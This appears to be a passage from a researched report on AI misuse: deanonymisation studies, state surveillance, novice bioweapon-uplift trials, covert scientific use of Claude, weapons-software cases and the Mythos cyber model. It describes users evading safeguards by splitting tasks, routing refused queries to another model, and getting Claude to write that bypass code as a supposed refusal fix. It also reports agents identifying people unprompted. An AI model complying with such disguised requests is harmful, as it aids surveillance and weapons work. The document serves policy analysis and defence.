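Being in a larger pool of accounts gives people surprisingly little extra protection. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% in a pool of 1,000 accounts to 55% in the pool of 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated that it would still be about 45% in a pool of a million.

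Someone named by such an attack should not conclude that it is 99% likely to be right. Every person in the experiment had an account in the pool, but a real investigator will often search for people who have none. Let *π* be the share of people searched for who do have an account, and *T* the recall. Let *M* be the share of account holders whom the attack matches to the wrong account, and *F* the share of people without an account to whom it assigns one anyway. Then

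precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

If *T* is 45% and *M* and *F* are both 0.5%, precision is about 99% when everyone has an account. But suppose a security service searches for the accounts of 100,000 people, of whom only 1,000 have one. It correctly finds 450 of them but also makes 500 false matches, 495 of them for people who have no account. Precision falls to 47%, even though *T*, *M* and *F* haven't changed. The service could check all 950 matches by hand, but a careless or brutal one might act on the list without checking.

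An attacker can also reduce false matches by accepting only those made with higher confidence. From a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a match to find, a simpler version of their attack could find about 9% of those matches, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct.

These results probably overstate the danger to someone who is careful, because people who link their account to LinkedIn have little to hide and may write freely about their jobs. The attack also works better on people who write more. In another Reddit test, it found 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves of their split profile, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

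*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) later used interviews instead of accounts. Wen and Li gave agents with web search 822 invented interviews based on real people whose identities the researchers knew. The best models, including the open-weight Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, named the right person in 47 to 48% of cases. In 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, however, Wen and Li could verify only 43 identifications (3.4%). The real people behind the invented interviews had all published a good deal about themselves, which most people have not.

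Removing names gave weak protection. When Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had already identified, at least one model still succeeded in 85% of them. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents given harmless tasks involving anonymised data can also identify people without being asked to.

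### Policing or repression

A system that connects telephones, faces and identity records can find a kidnapper or a journalist's source, and the software may be the same for both. Most states allow their police to intercept calls and search records without a suspect's consent. Anthropic's Usage Policy bans "non-consensual surveillance and profiling", which, taken literally, would cover much ordinary detective work.

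Domestic law is a fairly good test of whether surveillance through Lakana 360 is legitimate. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, and Anthropic says the consultant designed the platform to get around that rule. Users can request a dossier on any telephone number without showing legal authority. Mali's serious armed insurgency gives it legitimate reasons to intercept calls, but those reasons don't justify letting its intelligence service avoid court supervision.

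Legality is an inadequate test of surveillance where the law itself permits repression, as it probably did for the Chinese police who monitored petitioners. A provider that relied on legality alone would have to help every government that had first passed a suitable law. Outsiders therefore have to ask who chooses the targets and why, whether an independent court can refuse permission, and whether a wrongly accused person has any remedy. A warrant to trace a murder suspect's phone meets this standard far better than a list of people who might complain to the government.

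To apply the standard, a private company must judge the conduct of states, which is uncomfortable even when its judgment is right. It may also judge unevenly. Anthropic's published surveillance cases mostly concern China and Iran, where it does not offer Claude, so it could ban those users without losing an authorised government customer. The cases provide little evidence of how democratic governments use AI for surveillance. A government that openly pays for a model can also misuse it, for example by using a tool it bought to secure borders or detect tax fraud against protesters. The provider may then have to choose between enforcing its rules and keeping a large contract.

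### Data limits, provider bans and exceptions

Data minimisation means collecting only what a task requires and deleting it when the task is done. It protects people from thieves, dishonest officials and future governments, because none of them can search deleted records. Lakana 360 keeps the data behind its dossiers indefinitely. If a service collected records at a steady rate for five years but deleted each one after 90 days, it would hold about 5% of what it would have if it kept them all. But a tax authority has to keep tax records, and a state has to keep identity records like those that GTG-20006 stole. Deletion also doesn't protect data that has already leaked, including much of what went into fafsearch.

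Where a state does need records, it can limit how they are linked. Agencies can keep their databases separate, use a different identity number in each, and require a court order before anyone combines them. The Iranian units instead shared a system, Arman, that put a person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts in one file, with a tab for "action".

Separate identity numbers protect people less than they used to, because a model can match two records by their contents. Legal limits on linking records are still useful against officials who can be held to account, particularly if the system logs every search and someone outside the agency reviews the logs. The safeguard should also be outside the agency's control. In Lakana 360, the check for a court order was a setting in the intelligence service's own software, which the consultant left off by default.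 A telephone company that released records only after seeing the order would be harder to bypass, unless the state tapped the network directly.

AI providers' bans and safeguards have had mixed results. Bans stopped S2T's project at the pilot stage, and Claude refused some of the worst requests, including several for covert interrogation of Uyghurs. Claude was much less reliable when users hid their purpose. It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian operator, who was building spyware, but its safeguards worked less consistently once the operator divided the job into small programming tasks. Lermen and colleagues expect it to be similarly difficult to stop people from using AI to identify anonymous users, since each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

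*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) urges AI companies to do more against governments that pursue critics abroad. According to a Chinese-language summary of the proposals, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), providers could detect surveillance that is split into separate tasks by looking for suspicious combinations, such as one customer who monitors a community, locates its members, infers their politics and lists their weaknesses. The researchers also want companies to warn targeted communities. Google and Apple already warn their own users about state-backed attacks, but the people in a Claude user's dossier may never have used Claude, so a warning would often have to go to a whole community in its own language.

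Exceptions for governments make a ban harder to apply. In 2024 Anthropic said it might allow selected government customers to use Claude for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence, while keeping its ban on domestic surveillance. This distinction gives some protection to a customer's own citizens, but much less to people abroad. The Chinese bureau that monitored exiles in Vancouver could also have called its work foreign intelligence. The risk of abuse therefore depends largely on which governments the company selects and whether it can see how they use the model. A government may have good security reasons to run a model on its own closed network, but the provider then loses the kind of records that exposed most of the operations in Anthropic's report.

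## Trials of whether AI helps novices make biological weapons

AI developers planning for the worst cases of misuse concentrate on biological weapons, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. An attacker needs more explosives or poison to harm more people, but a pathogen (a virus or microbe that causes disease) multiplies in its victims, and one that passes easily between people could cause a pandemic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its aims preventing models from meaningfully advancing weapons on that scale and keeping such abilities out of novices' hands. There are so many novices that if AI could replace years of training, far more people could attempt an attack.

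Researchers cannot directly measure how much AI helps novices make biological weapons. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a study in which people tried to make a real weapon could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing the results could help attackers. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, especially on state programmes. Researchers therefore test models on relevant knowledge, ask people to write plans that nobody will carry out, or have novices do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Researchers have studied chemical weapons less.

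### Tests of knowledge and planning

The easiest evidence to gather comes from testing models with exam questions. On one test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts who took it. Developers can repeat such tests on every new model. But experts write the questions and include details that a novice might not notice or know how to describe. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far these scores are from an estimate of real danger.

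In planning trials, one group of people writes a plan with AI and another with only the internet, and experts grade the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published trials. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest studied 15 small teams and found no significant difference between those with and without AI. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70, but each group had only eight to ten people. A plan that earns a good grade may also fail in the laboratory.

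Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They estimated that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. Both groups of novices scored low, however. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives their scores as about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices either weren't getting the models' best answers or weren't using them well.

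### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks from 26 June 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI beforehand. The control group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results.

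Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two tested basic measurement. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

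The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. At the start, the models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available four days before the trial ended.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
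| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended regularly | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The difference on the core tasks is too small to mean much, since two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The only statistically significant difference in the table was the one among regular attenders.

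The range is wide because hardly any participants completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete them. At the internet group's actual completion rate, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step, which suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress even if they did not finish. In its summary, *Does frontier AI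 enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site called the overall pattern a positive trend.

The trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Completing all of the tasks would not have shown that a participant could do the same work in secret and at their own expense.

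### What a small average can hide

Comparing group averages can miss a large benefit to a few people. Suppose AI raised the chance of success from 6% to 90% for two of the 77 people in the AI group and did nothing for the rest. The group's expected success rate would rise by only about two percentage points, too little for a trial of this size to distinguish from chance. Even such a rare benefit would matter, because one person's success in making a biological weapon could be catastrophic.

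Smaller trials are even less likely to detect such a benefit. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who used Beam, the company's new model, with novices who used Kimi K3. Reflection was measuring marginal risk, so its baseline was a model that people could already download rather than the internet alone. Its scoring guide listed 14 elements that a plan would need to succeed in a laboratory, but Reflection did not test the plans in one. It says the results are not statistically significant.

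Hong and colleagues checked whether some types of people benefited more than others. They found no such difference when they divided participants by reasoning ability, experience of biology or experience of AI. But they could check this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people completed the harder tasks. The trial provides no evidence that anyone benefited greatly, but it could not exclude the possibility that a few people did.

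The results also go out of date quickly. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), counted four frontier models released while it was running. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites later work in which frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Users may also be getting better at using the models. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, though a novice can find it easier to photograph a failed experiment than to describe it.

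The METR author proposes a large trial about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to developing a major set of biology test questions, and finding staff who could run it well was harder than paying for it. The proposal suits hosted models, whose providers can strengthen safeguards if a trial reveals a problem, but the results would come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

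The trial was useful despite its uncertainty. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and several lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

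### Whether hands-on skill still stops novices

Many biologists think a lack of information was never the main obstacle. A would-be attacker also needs equipment, restricted materials and the ability to carry out delicate procedures. Much of that ability is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Even the AI group rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show people what to do with their hands. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reported in September 2026 that quite a few scientists considered existing precautions sufficient.

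In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argue that this view treats very different skills as a single barrier. They accept that expert judgment, such as working out why an unfamiliar experiment failed, takes years to acquire. But they say that people can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, and that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They point to the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter an international biology competition each year. Unlike an attacker working in secret, however, most of those students have teachers and can ask for help openly.

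The 2025 trial provides some evidence for each side. More than half of the internet-only group successfully grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor, but only 6.6% of the group completed all three core tasks.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks to find out why people had failed to assemble DNA. The original analysis counted 56 participants as having requested the right materials, but only 29 of them made their last attempt with a combination and method that could have worked. Many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Since 12 participants succeeded, the success rate at the bench might have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that had made clumsy laboratory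 work seem to be the main problem.

That weakens the case that hands-on skill is the decisive barrier, because a computer can choose the right pieces, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. But hands-on skill is still a barrier, since 17 of the 29 failed even with a workable plan, and the 29 may have been more capable than the others to begin with. A better model would probably have helped more people reach the bench with the right plan, but the reanalysis cannot show how many of them would then have succeeded.

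Models may also reduce the work people have to do. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can operate some biological design software by themselves, whereas earlier chatbots could only explain how to use it. This also lets experts test many more designs. No published laboratory trial has measured how much AI helps experts. Such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the work is new.

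None of the trials tested whether a group could raise money, obtain supplies without attracting attention and keep its members working together in secret. AI might help with some of these tasks too, but a laboratory exercise with everything provided cannot show how much.

### Safeguards added as a precaution

Developers began to add safeguards before they had firm evidence that their models could help a novice make a weapon. In 2025 three leading companies concluded from their own tests that they could no longer rule it out:

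- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model had reached the level of ability that requires them.
- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as having "High" biological capability, and described this as a precaution.
- Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning in its tests for biological and chemical risk.

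The protections included classifiers, which Anthropic at first used mainly to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. By 2026 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models would help trained scientists with dangerous research, so it restricted a much wider range of biology questions on Claude Fable 5. Other companies have published less informative assurances. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. That rate would still let through one request in 50, and users can try repeatedly.

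Introducing safeguards early is reasonable even though the largest trial found no clear uplift, because safeguards take months to build and a trial's results may arrive after the tested model is in wide use. Early use also gives developers time to reduce how often safeguards block harmless questions, including those from researchers who may be working on vaccines.

The precautions rarely extend to the specialised AI tools that biologists use, for example to design proteins. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Many of the most capable tools are free to download, and users can remove safeguards from open-weight tools, as they can from open-weight language models.

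### Biologists who hid their use of Claude

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support a biological weapons programme. The company withheld the names of countries and institutions, and said it was not accusing anyone of intending harm. The users were working scientists, so the trials with novices provide little evidence about them.

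The most worrying case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system better, and would have taken place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of biologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer arranged for another company's model to answer questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this after the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

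In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used two older, weaker models. Anthropic judged that these models mostly helped with routine analysis and editing. A customer of a different reseller got much more help from Claude Opus 5, a capable model that drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

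The other two cases involved toxins and venoms with possible medical uses. Claude's classifiers let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic built them to keep novices away from known weapons. One researcher asked Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports for a state research programme.

These cases are good evidence that scientists doing sensitive research want access to leading American models and will break the rules to get it, but weak evidence that they intend to build weapons. Any scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to evade its controls to use Claude, even for cancer research. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Scientists might describe their work vaguely to conceal a weapon or to protect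 an unpublished discovery. But the absence of an openly hostile purpose is not very reassuring, because the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, many of whom believed that their work was defensive or basic research.

The cases also do not show how much Claude added to what these scientists could do. Saving an expert a week of writing is uplift, but it may not change whether the research succeeds. Gounder (2026), a physician, responded to the cases in *Anthropic report*, objecting that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and pointing to gaps in US government rules for risky research.

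### Conventional weapons

The purpose was much clearer in six cases involving conventional weapons.

| Probable operator | Work done with Claude | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Freelance developers in Russia | Control software for a swarm of attack drones | Tested in simulation and loaded onto real circuit boards |
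| Chinese defence researcher | Software for choosing which air defences to jam or attack | Twelve versions |
| Someone linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | Specification and proposal for a system to intercept torpedoes | A proposal of more than 200 pages |
| Procurement manager in Moscow | Finding suppliers of goods with military uses and hiding the buyer | Tender documents and requests to suppliers |
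| Chinese defence intelligence writer | Research on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials |

The developers in the first four cases already had relevant expertise, and Claude mainly did the work of additional engineers or technical writers. The Yemeni group had one instance of Claude write code, another do research and a third review the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group concealed its purpose and spread the work over separate sessions. Within hours of the failed rocket test, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service.

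The Russian developers designed their drones to select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The Chinese researcher changed the targeting software's default scenario to 12 sites in Taiwan. These details leave little doubt about the software's purpose, but a simulation or a long proposal is far from a working weapon. Anthropic could not measure how much time Claude saved, because it saw only part of each programme and had no similar team working without AI for comparison.

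Bans may also have come too late to stop some of the work. The Yemeni group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude, and the Chinese researcher had another model on an internal network. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers aimed at weapons development and powerful explosives. These classifiers may do little to stop requests like the procurement manager's, because asking a supplier for a price is normal business.

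### Screening DNA orders

Controls outside the model can work whichever AI an attacker uses. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can screen each order by comparing the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. They can also check who the customer is before shipping. Bengio and colleagues regard synthetic DNA as probably the most straightforward route to a modified pathogen, so these companies are well placed to stop an attack. Unlike a chatbot's refusal, cancelling an order also denies the attacker physical material.

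Screening DNA orders protects best if every supplier does it. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites a 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Records would help investigators trace an order later, even if the supplier had missed its significance. Gounder counts DNA screening among the areas where current protections have gaps.

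Even universal screening would not affect laboratories that already hold dangerous samples, as the group studying the animal virus probably did. Screening against a list of known threats may also miss new designs. Researchers have already used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus, although it infects only bacteria. Checking customers is difficult for the same reason as in the Claude cases, because a scientist with a recognised employer and a plausible project may still be working for a weapons programme.

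ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a proposal for nine layers of defence. Its analysts think cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to be deterred. If three independent safeguards each stopped 90% of attempts, combining them would let through only one attempt in 1,000. Real safeguards are less independent, since someone with good credentials is likely to pass both an AI provider's review and a DNA company's.

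Other defences limit the damage after a release. Bengio and colleagues recommend better disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air, and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and AI could speed up vaccine development. These measures would work whether a state or a novice made the weapon. They would also save lives in natural outbreaks, so they are worth having even if AI gives attackers little help.

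## Claude Mythos and the restriction of dangerous capabilities

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, hoping they would fix flaws in that software before attackers had a comparable model.

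### What Mythos Preview could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Another had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times.

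Anthropic was more worried about what the model could do with flaws after finding them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into working exploits and join these into complete attacks. In Linux, for example, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine.

The table compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Firefox figures are Anthropic's own, as cited in CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. The other figures come from AISI's independent tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

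| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in part of the Firefox browser, in several hundred attempts | 181 | 2 |
| Complete 32-step attacks on a simulated company network, in ten attempts | 3 | 0 |
| Average number of steps completed in that attack | 22 | 16 |

Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. But the simulated network was undefended and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

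Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called its promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic PR move and, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Other AI systems could find serious ones. CERT-EU notes that one company's system had found all 12 of the flaws that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, announced in January 2026. Anthropic agreed that public models could find many flaws, but said they were worse at finding the subtlest ones and at exploiting what they found. AISI's results support the claim about exploitation, so Schneier's objection barely weakens Anthropic's main reason for withholding the model.

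Anthropic said it would release models of this class once it had safeguards that could reliably block their most dangerous uses. In May it said that no company, including itself, had developed such safeguards. They are difficult to build because defenders and attackers often make the same requests.

### Who joined Project Glasswing, and on what terms

Anthropic's eleven named launch partners were the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and nine technology companies, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services and the security firm CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model only for defensive work, which included attacking their own systems to test them, and agreed to share what they learned where they could.

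Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, which has code that anyone may read and reuse and is often maintained by volunteers.

On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before receiving access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

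Anthropic reported in its first update that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software by 22 May. It did not say how many they had repaired. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic itself also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows its figures for serious flaws and for all flaws. The figures for all flaws come from Openwall (2026), a security project that copied them from Anthropic's public dashboard.

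| Open-source flaws by 22 May 2026 | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | About 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 75 |

Security researchers examined 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094 (62%). Applying the 62% rate to the rest, Anthropic expected about 3,900 of the 6,202 to be both real and serious.

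### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, verifies security professionals and gives them more permissive models than the public gets. One of these, GPT-5.4-Cyber, is a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained further for defensive work. It can analyse a compiled program without its source code, which helps people study malware but also look for flaws in commercial software.

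In April the public could use the ordinary GPT-5.4 but had no access to Mythos Preview. Glasswing started with a short list of organisations whose software many others depend on. OpenAI's programme could reach defenders who would never appear on such a list, including individual researchers, but it had to assess many more people.

Anthropic soon moved closer to OpenAI's design. In June it released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 also blocked some legitimate security work, so whether a security company counted as a trusted defender affected its business.

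### The case for a head start

The argument for restricting such a model starts from the huge number of flaws already in the software people rely on. Most stayed hidden because finding them took rare skill and a lot of time. A model that makes them easy to find will help whoever uses it first. If defenders get it first, they can repair the worst flaws, leaving fewer for attackers who later get an equally good model. Repairs last, so even a short head start could have long-term benefits.

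In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, and it never said that restricting access would keep the capability scarce for long. The policy could therefore succeed only if defenders used the time well, the selected organisations' repairs also protected people outside the group, and hostile users did not gain access in the meantime.

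### Whether repairs can keep up

Organisations that own their code can repair it quickly, as Mozilla did with its 271 fixes. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Someone has to confirm each flaw and explain it to the maintainers, who then have to write and test a repair. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, but this average presumably excludes flaws that nobody had repaired yet.

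In May, Anthropic said that few flaws had been repaired partly because many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That explanation became weaker over the summer. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 repaired flaws, or 0.8% of all findings. Less than 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer, and of those, only about 8% had a known repair, up from 6% in May.

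At that pace, about 40 repairs a month, fixing the 3,900 serious flaws would take eight years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it and better tools could speed up the work. Repairing the most widely used programs first would also deliver more of the benefit sooner. But the estimate would have to be eight times too long for the work to fit within even the longest head start Anthropic expected.

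Schneier found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since attackers could use them. That reason does not apply to the number of flaws its partners have fixed, which would be the most useful evidence of whether the head start is working.

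Publishing a patch does not immediately protect users either, because companies typically take 30 to 60 days to install it, according to CERT-EU. CERT-EU also cites Google's estimate that attackers now exploit a newly disclosed flaw an average of seven days before its patch appears, compared with 63 days after disclosure in 2018. The average includes flaws that attackers found first, so it does not mean every patch comes too late.

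Other developers were catching up about as fast as Anthropic had predicted. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). By early December, eight months after the launch of Glasswing, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The head start gave defenders time to repair many flaws in major commercial products, but not most of the flaws Anthropic had found in open-source software.

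### Whether the chosen organisations protect everyone else

A few companies write software that billions of people use. When Microsoft or Mozilla repairs a flaw, a hospital in another country benefits as soon as it installs the update, even if it has never used Mythos. This is the best reason to start with a small group of software makers. But these companies cannot repair a hospital's badly configured server, or a program that a government agency wrote for itself. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools, when about 200 had it.

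The choice of organisations was also political, because all eleven named launch partners were headquartered in the United States. In May 2026 neither the European Commission nor ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once its new enforcement powers over AI companies began in August. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI took advantage of the dispute by offering the Commission its own model.

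On 29 May Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco and afterwards invited it to arrange access for ENISA. The Financial Times reported that ENISA and NATO had received access as part of the June expansion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official had confirmed the agency could not yet use the model, because the EU first had to set up secure access.

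The European side had two complaints. One was that its institutions could not use the model to defend themselves. European officials and experts disagreed about how serious this was. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that companies were already repairing flaws with less sophisticated models. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, CERT-EU had built its own testing system from publicly available models, and it had found real flaws. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, warned against concentrating on one model and neglecting basic security.

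The other complaint was that European authorities could not examine a model that might be used to attack them. They needed evidence of what the model could do to prepare for a new kind of attack, and in May they had to rely mainly on Anthropic's account and the British government's tests. Neither better access to public models nor repairs by American software companies would solve this.

Even organisations that Anthropic selects can lose access for reasons outside Anthropic's control. On 12 June, ten days after the expansion, the company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because of the American export order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to such models is now a privilege that the producing country can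 withdraw within days, even from its allies. A foreign water company that relies on Mythos to examine its own systems loses that ability after such a cutoff, though a foreign hospital still benefits from Mozilla's repairs.

### Whether access stayed contained

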